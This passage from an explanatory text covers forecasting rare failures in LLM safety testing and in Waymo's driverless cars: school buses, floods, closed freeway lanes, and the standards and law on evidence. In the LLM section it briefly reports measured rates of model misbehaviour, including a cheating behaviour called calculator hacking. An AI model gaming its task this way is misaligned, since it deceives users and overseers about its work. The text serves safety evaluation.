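and looked at the highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these scores often rise by a constant amount each time the number of prompts is multiplied by ten. Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the scores in the first two rows below. Extending the line gives the other two.

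| How rare the prompt is | Score | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.1 | 5.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.7 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.3 | 26% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues applied this to prompts seeking dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

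The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. Even if they do, the forecast can fail when the sample is too small to include the prompts that matter. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to misbehave. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. There is no reason to expect a line fitted to the other prompts to predict them. Schwarzer and Niekum found errors of this kind with real prompts marked as toxic. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word were too low for all 11 models they tested.

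Their solution is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model to make the forecast from the test match the results in the deployment. In two artificial tasks, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, the error for one small model typically fell by a factor of about 3. The training can improve forecasts only for the kinds of risk that appear in the full set of prompts, so a kind of prompt missing from that set could still produce an unexpected failure.

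### Replaying real conversations

Developers with an earlier product have a sample of how people use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They then measured how often the new replies showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After OpenAI released the model, they compared these rates with those in actual use.

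Across three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

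Overall, the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

The main advantage of this method over artificial prompts is that it estimates p from real use, but the sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files. It also reveals little about very rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies, which is what the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 conversations. The value of p also changes over time. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next one replaced it, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.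 Williams and colleagues had sampled from a long period to cover more situations, but later concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have given better predictions.

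## Rare situations in automated driving

Driverless taxi companies can monitor every mile their cars drive, which gives them unusually good evidence about rare situations. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs taxis in 15 US cities and has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its filings from 2025 and 2026 detail three kinds of failure, in which its cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. These situations are well known to driving instructors, though a driver may go months without meeting any of them.

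### Stopped school buses

When a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. According to Waymo's recall filing (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, NHTSA, 2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way. The software already had a rule against blocking buses, but the rule caused this problem only when combined with the new predictions.

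Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA published, Austin's school district complained of five violations after 5 November, although some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

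At least one later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Stopping to ask a person is a standard precaution when a system is uncertain, but the helper, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

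Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing in November 2026 whether the update had been adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, since the period after it was much longer than the period before. If there had been 12 incidents in the eight weeks before the update and 20 in the 40 weeks after it, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by two thirds. The real rates are not public because NHTSA withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

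Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though schools were on summer holiday for part of that period, and a violation is cited only if somebody sees it. The safety researcher Koopman argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases were probably the "tip of an iceberg", because many places have no enforcement cameras on their buses.

### Flooded roads

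Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that in April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio entered a flooded lane, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), appears to describe the same event. According to the filing, the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

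The car had therefore recognised the danger, and its mistake was in what it did next. If p is the probability that the water is too deep, the car should stop when

p × (cost of entering deep water) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless stop)

If entering deep water is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is deep is above about 0.1%. But on a fast road, a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. If that makes a needless stop 50 times as bad as before, the threshold rises to about 5%. The defect Waymo reported concerned only faster roads, where this trade-off is hardest.

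As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These restrictions work only if somebody predicts the flood. On 20 May a storm hit Atlanta, and another unoccupied car got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the streets had flooded before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, as it had already done in San Antonio. On 18 November it also paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

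### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The events in the table come from its July 2026 recall filing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone |
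| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 | Entered an active closure |

Waymo attributed the May events to its software, which sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In June the company installed an update that improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

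The November closure came a little over four months later. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in other states as well. It also announced two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for police directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The company was still developing the remedy for the closed-lane recall, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record).

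The failures came in clusters, as expected when every car runs the same software. If one car misreads a closed ramp, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. The 16 entries in the table are therefore closer to four independent failures than 16, which makes it hard to judge whether a fix has worked. In the first six months of public freeway rides, the table lists such failures on three days, or about one day every two months. At that rate, four months without one would occur by chance about 14% of the time (e⁻²), even if the update had changed nothing.

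### From one incident to a new release

A developer that learns of a flooded road has to find more examples, because one recording is too little to train or test on. The searching is a large job. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to NHTSA. At an average of 25 mph, that is 80,000 hours of driving a week, each hour recorded by several cameras. A typical data loop works as follows:

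1. **Triggers.** Software in each car saves a short recording when something suggests a problem, such as hard braking, a request for remote help or a disagreement between sensors.
2. **Similarity search.** Engineers retrieve the stored recordings that lie closest to the incident in a network's feature space.
3. **Labelling.** People check the results and mark what is in each scene and, where it matters, what the car should have done.
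4. **Retraining.** Engineers add some of the labelled scenes to the training set, usually with extra weight, and keep others for testing.
5. **Regression tests.** The new software has to handle the new scenes without failing on a library of old ones.
6. **Staged release.** The company installs the software on a few cars, watches them, and then extends it to the rest.

Suppose the fleet encounters a flooded road once every 100,000 miles, or 20 times a week. A trigger that catches 90% of these but also fires by mistake once every 1,000 miles would save 18 useful recordings and about 2,000 useless ones each week. The similarity search puts the recordings most likely to show a flooded road at the top of the list, so people don't have to watch them all.

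Both tools can miss rare situations. A trigger based on hard braking or the network's uncertainty will miss a case where the car drives smoothly past a school bus and the network is confident, so the developer also needs outside signals, such as citations and footage from the cameras on buses. A similarity search relies on the network's features, so if these barely distinguish deep water from a wet road, most of the results of a search for deep water will be wet roads.

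The right label is sometimes an action rather than the name of an object. In the 2025 school-bus fault, the cars had already stopped for the bus, so another 10,000 pictures labelled "school bus" might have changed little. Engineers needed examples or rules for how long to wait.

That fault also shows why the regression tests matter, since a change to one part of the software broke behaviour that depended on another part. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the fault. Even if new software passes 300 independent school-bus scenes, the 3/n rule only puts its failure rate below about 1%, so a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a week could still illegally drive past up to ten of them.

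### Generated scenes

Developers can also use a learned simulator to create scenes that their cars have never recorded. The simulator is a generative network trained on driving recordings. It predicts the next sensor readings from the recent ones and the car's next action. Engineers can start from an ordinary street and change the weather, add a vehicle or close a lane, then see how the driving software responds. Replaying a recording cannot test this properly, because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does.

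For the school-bus fault, such a simulator could generate hundreds of scenes with different lights, street layouts and waiting times. It could also show what happens after the car stops, which is when the software went wrong. A generative model should be most reliable for these scenes because they are variations on a situation in the recordings.

Floods are harder to simulate. Shallow and deep water can look much the same to a camera, and the difference matters only once a car drives in. If few cars in the recordings did so, the simulator has little data on what happens next, and it may show a car driving smoothly through water that would carry it away. Driving software trained on such scenes would learn to treat dangerous water as safe, however realistic the scenes looked.

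A simulator also leaves out whatever its makers didn't think to include. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), engineers at the car-parts company Robert Bosch, raise a version of this problem in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. They point out that nobody can specify a driving environment in full detail, because the possible combinations are practically infinite. They suggest recording in many real conditions instead of relying on test tracks or synthetic data, so that the data also include details nobody thought to specify.

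Austin's test with seven real buses had the same limitation as a simulator because people chose what to stage. A four-hour test of lights and stop arms was unlikely to include a helper in Michigan giving the wrong answer, which happened the following month. An engineer could add that error to a simulation now that it has happened.

A developer could test whether generated scenes improve driving on real roads by training the software with and without generated floods, then comparing the two versions on recordings of real floods. Performance in the simulator is much weaker evidence, as the results for synthetic fog suggest.

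### What crash statistics can show

Waymo reports a good overall safety record. According to Potter, the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It told The Independent that its cars have a twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians.

Differences this large are easy to detect for common events. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. At the national rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause roughly 76 injuries and one death over that distance. If an 82% reduction applied to the injuries, there would be about 14, a gap that luck could not plausibly explain. Luck matters much more for deaths, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 34% chance of covering 100 million miles without one.

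The comparison also has to cover similar driving conditions. A company that suspends its service during storms avoids some of the most dangerous miles, while many people keep driving. Unless the human figures exclude the same storms, part of the difference will come from when the cars drive rather than how well they drive.

Crash statistics are least useful for detecting a fault in one software release. The 12 school-bus citations span about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove some 14 million miles. At the human rate, we would expect 0.16 deaths over that distance. If the release had doubled the risk of death, the expected number would have been 0.31, and the most likely count would still have been zero. The fault caused no collisions, so it would not have appeared in the crash figures. Waymo found it by counting instances of the dangerous behaviour.

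An excellent average can therefore hide a serious weakness in a rare situation, as it did for the X-ray network that missed untreated collapsed lungs. Conversely, videos of driverless cars in floodwater are weak evidence of whether the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. According to Waymo's figures, they are much safer.

### What the standards and the law accept as evidence

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. It assumes that engineers write a complete specification and then check the software against it. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explained why this doesn't suit a neural network. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and an incomplete training set can't replace a specification. They assessed the standard's checking methods, weighting each by how strongly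 the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the methods could still be used. With a specification but a network that people can't interpret, 97% of the testing methods could still be used, but only 26% of the design verification methods could.

ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. It divides driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The road-sign reader can illustrate all four groups:

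| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clear stop sign, which the network reads correctly | A snow-covered stop sign, which it misread in testing |
| Unknown | A new sign requiring drivers to stop, which it mistakes for an ordinary stop sign | The same new sign, which it mistakes for a speed limit |

The lower row adapts an example from Abrecht and colleagues. The network is wrong in both cases, but the car stops in one and drives on in the other.

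Developers try to move scenarios out of the hazardous column and to discover unknown ones. For known scenarios, they can offer test results as evidence. For unknown ones, the standard requires them to validate that the remaining risk is acceptable, and to keep monitoring cars in use to check that estimate and find new risks. A scenario can also become more hazardous, as stopping for a school bus did when Waymo changed its software, although the buses and the law had stayed the same.

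Risk in this sense is

risk = exposure × severity

An event with a severity of 1 that happens once in 10,000 miles carries the same risk as one with a severity of 1,000 that happens once in 10 million miles. Abrecht and colleagues explain that ordinary training accounts only for exposure, so developers have to add severity through reweighting or resampling.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles, including the data used to develop it. Developers derive requirements for a dataset from the vehicle's safety requirements, analyse how gaps and errors in the data could cause harm, and collect evidence that the data meet the requirements. This process makes developers list the rare situations they expect, but it can't identify the ones they have left out.

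Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and how to address them. The article sets no minimum number of examples for a rare situation. Because floods are rare, a dataset that accurately represents normal traffic can contain almost none, so "representative" has to mean more than matching how often situations occur on the road.

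Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for AI built into regulated products, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. For carmakers, the relevant date is when the vehicle rules change.

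Regulators may also demand evidence about a particular weakness. Before Waymo's driverless cars can return to California's freeways, the state wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This demand is narrower and easier to test than one for general evidence of safety.

### Whether developers can work through the tail

Some engineers expect to make driverless cars safe by teaching them to handle one rare situation after another. Others think the list will never end, and that cars need a general ability to handle situations they have not seen. Much depends on how quickly frequency falls from the more common situations to the rarer ones. Suppose there are a million kinds of difficult situation, and developers fix the most common ones first. The table shows what share of difficult encounters would remain under two assumptions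 about the frequency of the i-th most common kind.

| Kinds fixed | Share remaining if frequency is proportional to 1/i | Share remaining if it is proportional to 1/i² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 0.006% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 0.0005% |

In the right-hand column, working through the list succeeds quickly. In the middle column, each further gain of 16 percentage points takes ten times as many fixes as the previous gain. Abrecht and colleagues warn about heavier tails like this one, where events remain too common to ignore. A developer can estimate the tail's shape from fleet data by using the Good–Turing method and tracking how quickly new kinds of situation appear.

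The table is too pessimistic in that a fix for one situation may also help with others. But it also assumes that fixes last and work completely, which is too optimistic. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the June update, and a routine release created the school-bus fault.

The usual general-purpose response to an unfamiliar situation is to slow down, stop or ask for help. This avoids having to foresee every case, but it isn't always safe. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that stopped cars blocked traffic during floods in San Francisco, and that others had halted at intersections during an earlier power cut. In Austin, asking for help failed because the helper was wrong.

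Most failures like Waymo's are poor evidence that driverless cars can't cope with the unfamiliar, though people sometimes cite them as proof. The cars had stopped for the school buses and had detected the water in San Antonio, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have added little. Better decisions about familiar dangers would have helped more. The closed lanes are stronger evidence, because the software sometimes failed to recognise the closures, and the cars still mishandled new ones after an update meant to improve recognition.

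A developer that claims its software can handle unfamiliar situations in general could test the claim by retraining the software without recordings of one condition, such as police officers directing traffic. If the software still stopped for an officer's raised hand in most of those recordings, that would be good evidence for the claim.
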